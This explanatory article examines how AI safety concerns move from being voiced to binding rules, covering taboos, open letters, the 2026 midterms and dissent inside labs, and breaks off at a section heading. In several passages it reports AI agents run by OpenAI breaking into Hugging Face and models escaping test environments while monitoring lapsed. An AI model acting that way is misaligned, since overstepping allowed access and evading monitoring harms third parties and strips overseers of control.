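# How AI safety concerns gain political traction inside labs and in public debate

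## What it means for a safety concern to be taken up

AI safety is the branch of research and policy that aims to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. Since about 2014, researchers, company employees and campaigners have repeatedly warned of such harm. A few of these warnings changed what companies built or what legislatures passed. Many led to little more than a speech or a summit, and some led to rules that their makers later weakened or withdrew.

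The gravest of these warnings is about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, trace this danger to a system's ability to deceive and manipulate people, or to copy and improve itself without human help. A system with such abilities might pursue goals its makers never intended. A related concern is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system's skills to deliberately cause harm, for instance by attacking a power grid or designing a pathogen. More immediate harms, such as lost jobs and the electricity that data centres consume, compete with loss of control for attention, but sometimes help bring it into political debate.

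A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", so they tend to use computing power. A 2026 Utah bill written by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

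A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A typical clause might require the company to hold back a model until certain protections are in place if tests show that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. By November 2026, both Democrats and Republicans in Congress were supporting bills to make such frameworks compulsory, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

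### A short timeline

- 2014–15: The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sets off a debate about machines that outperform humans at nearly everything. Scholars and industry figures endorse the concern, but mostly as a technical problem and not a political one, as Pueyo (2018) observed in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. More than 30,000 people sign.
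- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first "AI Safety Summit", at Bletchley Park.
- Early 2025: The same series reaches Paris as the "AI Action Summit". US vice-president JD Vance tells it: "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."
- July 2026: AI agents that OpenAI is running break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading labs ask the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, Fortune (2026) reported.
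- September 2026: Six technology companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress after a campaign in which AI was a prominent issue.

### Five stages

Uptake means that a concern changes what an organisation, a legislature or an electorate does, and not only what it says. It comes in degrees:

1. Someone voices the concern.
2. People can say it without penalty. An employee who raises it keeps her standing with colleagues, and a politician who raises it does not come across as a crank.
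3. It is on the agenda of those who decide. A board or a committee chair gives it time and has to settle on an answer, even if the answer is no.
4. Those people adopt a rule or commitment: a statute, a safety framework, a signed promise.
5. They keep the rule when it is costly, which usually means a late release, lost revenue or ground given up to a rival.

This order is common but not fixed. A government frightened by an incident can pass a rule while employees at the companies involved still keep quiet. Concerns also fall back to earlier stages. The organisers of the AI summits dropped "safety" from the name between the Bletchley and Paris meetings.

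Fiefia's bill is a clear example of a concern that stopped at stage three. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A Utah House committee passed it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate. Utah's developers therefore had no new duty, even though legislators had weighed the concern seriously.

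The gap between stages three and five is also where research is thinnest. Sociologists have studied what protest movements achieve for decades, yet *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) still found little systematic research on the subject. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) urged scholars to study how movements affect institutional politics beyond the agenda-setting stage. An obvious reason researchers stop at that stage is that hearings and headlines are easy to count. To find out whether a company keeps a rule when it conflicts with the company's interests, an observer has to wait for such a conflict and then know what the company would have done without the rule.

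### What uptake is not

Surveys measure awareness. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. No government had made that a rule when their paper appeared in May 2026. People can hold an opinion for years without voting on it, and their representatives can tell which opinions affect votes.

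Publicity about AI's power is even further from uptake, although it often sounds similar. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The White House wanted a term that captured the technology's promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An official whom campaigners persuade only that AI is immensely powerful may conclude that it needs restraint, or equally that his country needs more of it, sooner.

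Some safety talk changes no decision. In 2026 the United States joined more than 80 countries in signing the New Delhi Declaration, which came out of another AI summit. The declaration is non-binding and has "secure and trusted AI" as one of its seven pillars, MeriTalk reported. One can judge such texts by asking whether any decision would have gone differently if nobody had raised the concern. It is hard to name one for a declaration that covers economic growth, science and social good as well as security.

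By the same test, a safety concern can be taken up without anyone mentioning safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, advises campaigners to look for policies that reduce AI risk and also serve goals officials already have. Her examples include preparing for attacks on critical infrastructure and building the government's own ability to monitor AI. A minister who funds such monitoring for national security has done something about the risk, even if the announcement doesn't mention safety. Counting how often officials say "safety" will therefore overstate uptake in some cases and understate it in others.

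### Three arenas

At a frontier developer, the chief executive and the board decide what to train and when to release it. Researchers and engineers cannot overrule them, but they can object, refuse work or leave. Because the company depends on their skills, managers have some reason to listen.

Governments are the second arena, where decision-making power is divided among many bodies. In the United States, Congress writes statutes, agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce existing law, and each state passes its own laws. Disputes over whether to put an issue on the agenda can be about jurisdiction as much as substance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the November election, some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would reduce their own committees' powers.

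The public, the third arena, decides directly only in elections and ballot measures. In November 2026, US voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that this was the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. But zoning rules for data centres have little to do with loss of control. Voters reach the equivalent of stage five when they stick with a candidate who favours AI rules even though they prefer an opponent on another issue.

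Pressure on one institution often changes what another does. *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) argues that protesters can shift government policy by targeting the companies that oppose a reform and weakening their opposition, whereas researchers who study protest usually assume that the best way to win a reform is to press the politicians in charge of it. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *The complex agenda-setting power of protest*, also argue that protest affects the political agenda in several steps, some of them indirect.

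AI safety concerns reach labs and lawmakers by several indirect routes. Lab employees appeal to Washington because they think no company can realistically slow down alone. The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and lawyers expect it to compel executives to testify. That gives those executives an incentive, which their competitors do not provide, to care about safety records. Voters change who sits in Congress, and members then revise their bills. Sixteen days after the election, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan published an outline for reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers, so that it would leave stricter state laws in place. The earlier text would have barred new state obligations in three areas, including incident reporting. The coming Democratic majority explains that revision at least as well as any message from voters about AI.

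### Three hard cases

A signed open letter reaches stage one or stage two, depending on who signs it. An outside academic's signature adds another voice, but when chief executives and employees sign, their colleagues learn that they can say the same thing at work. The May 2023 statement did this for extinction risk, which may be the most a single sentence can do. Letters rarely get further on their own. The March 2023 signatories wanted a six-month pause, but no frontier developer announced one. The employees who signed in July 2026 stopped short of calling for a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and their request reaches stage three only if officials take it up.

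A voluntary accord looks like stage four, since companies adopt a commitment in public. The strength of that commitment depends on whether an outsider could tell that a company had broken it. When the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in 2023, it spoke of "safety, security, and trust" and promised that an executive order and legislation would follow (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). An outsider can't check whether a company has delivered trust by a given date. The accord of September 2026 has no formal enforcement mechanism either, but its signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That promise is modest, but outsiders will be able to tell whether the signatories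 kept it. The accord is therefore at a weak stage four, with stage five untested.

A pledge that is later dropped is the hardest case to classify. The best-known example among developers is Anthropic's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which the company dropped in February 2026, as Semafor reported that month. Among governments, Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, then rewrote it before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against it. The version that Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026 relies on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

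A safety concern can be taken up to some degree even if the resulting pledge is later dropped. While a commitment stands, it can shape budgets, hiring and test schedules, and some of those effects outlast it. Withdrawing a promise is embarrassing, and a company or state has little reason to do it if the promise doesn't constrain it. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the promise had begun to bind. Dropped pledges reached stage four and failed at stage five, which makes them more informative than the many pledges that nobody has yet had a reason to break.

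### Why the evidence is hard to read

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so there are very few cases to study. These companies also hire each other's staff and watch each other's announcements, so if four of them adopt similar frameworks within a year, that may be one case rather than four.

Possible causes also occur at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whittlestone attributes the turn away from safety between 2023 and 2025 to changes of government, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of international competition, but the sequence of events doesn't show how much each contributed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the 2026 midterm results as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's donors, but also describes a national swing that carried Democrats to victory in Texas and South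 Carolina. A Democrat who campaigned on AI that year and won might therefore have won by campaigning on something else. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but because that figure combines the two, we can't tell how many voters feared losing control of machines and how many were angry about electricity bills.

Most of the people who know what happened have a stake in how others see it. Two rival funding networks spent heavily on the midterms. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, wants stricter rules, and Leading the Future wants lighter ones. Public First's co-founder called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But at the time of the count in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), 41 of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed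 had won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. Neither tally shows much by itself because, as White (2026) explained in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, most of the races that crypto and AI money entered were in safe seats, where the favoured candidate was going to win anyway. Some scholars have a stake too. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of the risk are rising and that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.

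Historians give extra weight to witnesses who speak against their own interest, but it is hard to say where an AI company's interest lies. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) treated this as a sign of real fear inside the company. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts. Pachocki's statement could reflect either real fear or an interest in such rules.

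## Taboos and how they break

Before a board or a legislature can consider a concern, someone has to be willing to raise it. A taboo is an expected penalty for saying something. A researcher under a taboo keeps quiet because she expects that speaking would make her lose her colleagues' respect, her influence over managers or her job. This expectation can silence her even if nobody would carry out the penalty. One researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote in 2025 about having felt "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, though in hindsight there had often been nothing concrete to be afraid of.

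Some people keep quiet about a risk because they think it is negligible, and others because it is taboo. Anonymous surveys help to tell these reasons apart, because only people held back by a taboo might answer differently there than on a conference stage.

Legal secrecy differs from a taboo because a company can end it by releasing staff from their contracts, but can't stop colleagues from thinking less of someone who speaks out. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing their concerns to outsiders, The Hill reported. Six of the 13 withheld their names, but we can't tell whether they feared lawyers or colleagues, since anonymity protects against both.

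### How a group hides its views from itself

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for publicly stating a view one doesn't privately hold because one expects social penalties for honesty. Each person who does this misleads everyone trying to work out what the group thinks. If enough people do it, they create pluralistic ignorance, where most members of a group privately doubt a norm but wrongly believe that the others accept it. In a familiar example, a lecturer asks for questions, and each confused student sees no raised hands and concludes that everyone else has understood.

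The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how such a group can stay silent for years and then speak all at once. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will join. Granovetter's example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to an open letter. Suppose 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee at 0 signs first, the employee at 1 signs after seeing one name, the employee at 2 signs after seeing two, and so on until all 100 have signed.

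If the employee with threshold 1 becomes slightly more cautious and moves to threshold 2, the letter ends with a single signature. The employee at 0 still signs, but everyone else needs to see at least two names first. The average threshold has risen by only one hundredth of a signature, yet an outsider comparing the two letters would conclude that the first workforce was unanimous and that nobody in the second agreed with the one person who signed.

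Several things could rescue the failed letter. If a respected scientist from outside the group signs unconditionally, the letter has two names, so both employees at threshold 2 sign and the rest follow. If the organisers soften the wording so that each employee needs one name fewer, everyone signs in that case too. A frightening incident could lower thresholds in the same way. Granovetter's model therefore explains why a taboo can break quickly, but nobody can use it to work out what broke the taboo from the final count alone.

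### Speaking of extinction

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was arguing that the danger was too remote to work on, but graduate students could also tell from the joke how a leading figure in their field might regard them if they worked on it.

Anonymous surveys suggest that many of Ng's colleagues were less dismissive. In 2016 a team led by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, polled researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median was again 5% when Grace's team repeated the question in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in late 2023.

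Researchers became much more willing to voice safety concerns in public over those years. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, and in May the Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement on extinction. TIME described it as the most unified statement that AI's leaders and scientists had yet made on the subject. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most honoured scientists, signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. After that, employees of those companies who spoke of extinction were raising a concern that their own chief executives had publicly endorsed.

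Because the median stayed at 5%, the norm probably moved more than private opinion did. But only about a fifth of the researchers Grace's team contacted replied. Unsure respondents also tend to choose round numbers like 5%, so the median could have stayed the same even if opinion shifted. The rival explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded people directly, and safety researchers still disagree about this. In 2025, one argued that a few people who speak honestly can move a whole profession. Another replied that opinion in Washington had shifted because the public could try ChatGPT for itself, so the shift was no evidence that brave statements work.

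Taboo also doesn't explain why people are silent about a risk they have never heard of. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most policymakers have not heard of extinction risk. Alfour, who devised a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to address that risk, thinks policy organisations worry too much about respectability because they mistake ignorance for resistance. That may well be right about legislators, but ignorance can't explain silence among staff at frontier developers, who know the argument well.

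### Proposing to slow down

Even people who spoke freely about extinction had a second taboo, against trying to slow AI down. In her December 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", Grace observed that people who thought AI might kill everyone had put remarkably little effort into slowing it, and often treated the idea as extreme or hopeless. Some didn't want to make enemies of AI researchers, who were often their friends and whose cooperation they needed. Grace replied that societies have held back other technologies despite their value, such as human cloning, and that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it before examining the option.

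The pause letter appeared three months later. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that developers went on to train models substantially more powerful than GPT-4. But outsiders could now propose a halt without much embarrassment. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it would be safe. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety reported on it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right.

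On 19 September 2025, Buteau and Bagiński (2025) published *Safety researchers should take a public stance* on the forum LessWrong. They urged lab employees who privately wanted a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at most intellectual work, to say so openly, because silence hinders common knowledge. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know. Without that, an employee who would support a coordinated halt has no reason to expect that others would too. The post included a composite conversation with a friend at a lab who refused to speak out because he would lose face with his colleagues and might be fired.

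Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in the comments. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and preferred to push for policies that governments might adopt. He argued that a public statement would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the company. If a researcher made one blunt remark on a podcast, he expected the press office to stop approving her interviews and senior managers to think of safety researchers as troublemakers, though he didn't expect the lab to sack her. He added that some people were silent because they disagreed.

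Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and favours a halt, answered that officials notice when lab staff never say they would prefer everyone to stop. Nanda replied that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees would say it. Soares conceded 50 might be hard to reach at the time, but thought even 12 respected people at one lab would change what their colleagues felt able to say. An Anthropic employee added that he regularly voiced such views at work with little social penalty, but doubted this was true elsewhere.

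### *Pacing the Frontier*

Ten months later, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

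The signatories wanted the means to pause or slow AI development to exist in case they were needed, such as a way to verify that a rival who promises to slow down has done so. They didn't ask anyone to pause or slow down, or name conditions under which anyone should. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". Within a day, despite the signatories' careful wording, Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that they were calling for a slowdown in AI development.

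A copy of the list saved on launch day has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total had reached 1,273 by 30 July (Le360, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), so about 86% of the 2 August total was there on the first day. This matters for the threshold model because the organisers, mainly Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, published over a thousand names together, so hardly anyone had to go first in public.

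Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that Hassabis, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did not sign. It attributes Hassabis's absence to political calculation, since he had earlier shown some sympathy for slowing down. If that guess is correct, the head of a frontier developer was falsifying his preferences too.

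Most employees did not sign. Andrew Trask estimated the share who did by dividing each company's signatures by the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. His results, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, were 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. The denominators are rough and include many people who don't work on frontier models. Some of the other 96% will have disagreed, some will have been afraid to sign, and many had probably never seen the text. On launch day, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, were anonymous, preferring that their colleagues or the public not find out.

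### Was the forecast wrong?

Nanda's forecast of 50 was about employees who would say that they wanted everyone to stop, including their own company. The 1,134 people who signed in 2026 asked for tools instead, so their number does not refute it. His forecast remains untested because nobody has yet invited lab staff to sign the stronger statement with comparable organisation and senior backing.

Nanda's own signature is good evidence that wording mattered. In 2025 he objected to the ban that Buteau and Bagiński wanted employees to endorse, but in the same exchange he called a milder statement by Leo Gao of OpenAI obviously reasonable. Gao had written that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe seemed "really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. In July 2026 Nanda signed *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that making sure the option exists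 "is obviously good". His position had hardly changed, but he now had a text that matched it. Gao, who had been saying much the same in public all along, signed too. Two people are a tiny sample, but we rarely know what the same people said before and after.

The narrow wording also drew support for building the option from people who disagree about using it. One OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, wrote that they were "not in favor of stopping" and would fight a permanent pause. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

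The break-in at Hugging Face probably hurried some people into signing, but it does not seem to have been the main reason they signed. OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its models were responsible, and Nolan thought the incident had spread alarm inside the labs. However, the statement is about automated research and does not mention the break-in, and in June Anthropic had already called for tools to pace development. An incident at OpenAI should also have moved OpenAI's staff most, but Anthropic's staff signed at about three times their rate.

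Seniority could explain that gap. Anthropic's chief executive signed and Google DeepMind's did not, and a larger share of Anthropic's staff signed. Signing is hardly dissent when the boss has signed too. But Anthropic has also long attracted people who worry about AI, so its staff might have signed in large numbers without Amodei. Meta employees signed without their chief executive's approval, though the company's chief scientist also signed. On the day the statement came out, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Sixty-two of his employees had signed by that evening.

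Some people had also changed their minds. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now half wished it were harder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the new mood to a summer of unsettling leaps in capability. David Krueger, who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signatories felt a general unease with many causes. Measuring how far opinion moved would require anonymous polls of lab staff from before and after that summer, and nobody seems to have conducted them.

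On this evidence, the wording was the main reason the list of signatories reached four figures, while senior names made it safe to join and the incident affected the timing. The taboo that broke was the one against asking for preparations for a slowdown. Asking for a slowdown itself may still carry a penalty, and the 267 anonymous signatories suggest that even the milder request carried one for some people.

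### Do such letters serve the companies?

Critics of the statement suspected a commercial motive, as critics of the 2023 statements had. Their case can be put in four steps:

1. AI companies gain if the government restricts who may build frontier models, or if the public believes that their products are immensely powerful.
2. People who gain from a claim tend to make it whether or not it is true.
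3. The signatures of these companies' leaders and staff are therefore no evidence of danger.
4. Officials should therefore treat the statement as lobbying or advertising and disregard it.

Step 1 has some merit, because leading companies might like a limit on pace that preserves their lead, especially if they helped write it. On 27 July, the day before the statement appeared, Anthropic also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's. Willison sets this beside an open letter of 24 July in which 235 companies defended both distillation and models that anyone may download. A crackdown would benefit a company whose models rivals want to copy. But a limit on the pace of the frontier would bind the leading companies first, and might not affect a start-up far behind them. OpenAI both signed the July letter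 defending open models and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which would be odd if it were trying to shut out competitors.

Another problem with the advertising version is that talk of danger, though it may impress investors, also threatened sales that summer. In the two months before the statement, Nolan reports, US officials had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. A company that told Washington its models might escape control risked more such restrictions.

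Step 2 applies to chief executives with large shareholdings, but less well to an anonymous engineer, who gets no publicity from signing, although she may also own shares.

The argument goes wrong at step 3. A witness with a stake in the matter deserves less trust than one without, but still some, and the sensible response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on her word. Hugging Face supplied some. It had no reason to flatter OpenAI's models, and it detected and contained the intrusion itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own tests. So officials can reasonably decline to count a thousand signatures as a thousand independent expert opinions, but they have little reason to ignore the signatories' concerns.

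Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, separately accused the signatories of inconsistency: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories' answer is that whoever stops alone hands the lead to someone else. John Schulman, a signatory who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, seemed to find that answer incomplete. He said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge", and that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

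### Too quiet or too loud

Soares thought that the signatories had understated the danger. In a clause-by-clause critique that thezvi reproduced, he objected to their opening remark that a better future "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed at once. thezvi agreed that the sentence was weak but defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures. Both have a point, because a text that a thousand people with different views can sign can make only their shared views common knowledge, and a reader can't tell from it how many of them are terrified. Preference falsification can therefore continue even among people who sign, if they agree to wording that understates their fears.

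Other people worry that researchers have issued warnings too early and too often. One safety researcher in the 2025 exchange had signed the 2023 pause letter and now thought it "a bit premature". On this view, early calls for a pause risk using up the credibility and political will that a later call will need. A critic can point out that developers ignored the 2023 letter, trained far stronger models and caused no catastrophe. That is a fair point against anyone who predicted disaster within months. It is weak evidence about a danger that the signatories expected from later, more capable systems, but a busy official may not draw the distinction.

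A co-author of the LessWrong post replied that the May 2023 statement had aged better than the pause letter. Its signatories had ranked a risk without setting a date or demanding a particular measure, so later events couldn't make them look foolish, and campaigners could still show it to a sceptical politician years later. *Pacing the Frontier* is partly protected in the same way, since a request to prepare doesn't fail if the emergency never comes. The drawback is that such texts give officials little to act on and no deadline.

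It is hard to tell from the response in 2026 whether repeated alarms have made officials stop listening. On 3 September the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote that AI agents' recent behaviour should "serve as a warning shot to us all", and openly described models "going rogue" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). But these legislators had already publicly committed themselves to AI safety. Alarm fatigue, if it exists, will show first among politicians who were never convinced, and few of them issue statements explaining why they have stopped listening.

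## Rules and habits that govern dissent inside a lab

An employee who has overcome the taboo still has to get her concern to someone who can act on it. For the concern to change what the company does, and for colleagues to follow her example, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices a problem and sees it as one.
2. She reports it.
3. A person or committee with authority hears the report.
4. They change a decision because of it.
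5. She keeps her job and her standing.

Before the break-in at Hugging Face, one concern at OpenAI got through three of these steps and failed at the fourth. Two employees emailed executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints its account. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, no new safeguards followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. Both accounts can be true, because a channel can deliver a warning to the right person without requiring that person to act on it.

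Warnings about theft had failed in much the same way for years. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, staff told OpenAI's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get at the company's technology too easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. One worry was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where engineers could read about projects they weren't working on. OpenAI replied that it stores its most sensitive work separately. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* cites one source as saying that a senior executive moved a quarter of one division's engineers to security work in August 2026, a month after the break-in.

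These stories come from people who turned out to be right. Warnings that managers heeded, or ignored without harm, rarely make the news. We therefore know that decision-makers can fail to act on a warning that reaches them, but not how often this happens.

### How a danger comes to look normal

Sometimes a warning fails earlier, because the people who see the problem no longer consider it one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this in the history of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and under the original design no hot gas should have reached them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the ring could survive more, and cleared the next flight. Later flights came back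 with further damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm the calculation.

The day before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. The worst booster leak so far had occurred on the coldest launch. NASA's managers challenged the engineers' data, which were patchy, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety rule, nothing bad follows, and the departure gradually becomes the new rule. Vaughan argued that the managers followed NASA's procedures and believed they had already accepted the risk. She rejected the simpler explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives under pressure from the schedule.

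Evidence from OpenAI fits both explanations. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. That looks like Vaughan's process if staff had come to see small escapes as a normal nuisance of testing. But the executives who received the two employees' emails had been explicitly warned and responded with a release date, which looks more like a gamble.

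The two problems need different remedies. A company that has grown used to its anomalies needs outsiders who will still find them shocking. If managers are knowingly trading safety for speed, outsiders will only tell them what they already know, and the company needs someone who can overrule them. Internal incident records might settle which problem OpenAI had, because they would show whether staff had judged earlier escapes acceptable, as shuttle engineers did with the O-rings.

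### Safe within the team

Whether people report a problem they see depends on how they expect colleagues to react. Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, calls a team psychologically safe when its members share a belief that they can ask questions, admit mistakes and object without embarrassment or punishment. In the 1990s she compared drug errors across hospital units and found that the better-led units recorded more errors, not fewer as she had expected. She concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to report errors, and that nurses elsewhere were hiding them.

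Her finding makes it hard to judge a lab by the number of concerns its staff raise, because an unused hotline might mean that nothing is wrong or that staff are afraid to call.

Psychological safety within a team also doesn't give the team influence over the rest of the company. In 2023 Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and two colleagues published an interview study of technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. They found that companies' stated principles had little connection with what product teams did. Product launches took priority, and managers rewarded what they could measure, which ethics rarely is. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. People who raised problems therefore did so at their own risk, and the risk was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds.

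A small interview study can't show how common these obstacles were, and the industry has changed a great deal since. But the first obstacle closely resembles the reply OpenAI's executives gave to the two employees. The third also appears in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), which describes a cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealists to build safeguards and backs them for a while. Executives then lose interest and cut the team's funding, some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility.

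Much of the evidence comparing frontier developers comes from company documents. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies on safety and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published it only after journalists exposed the agreements it was asking departing staff to sign.

### The price of speaking after leaving

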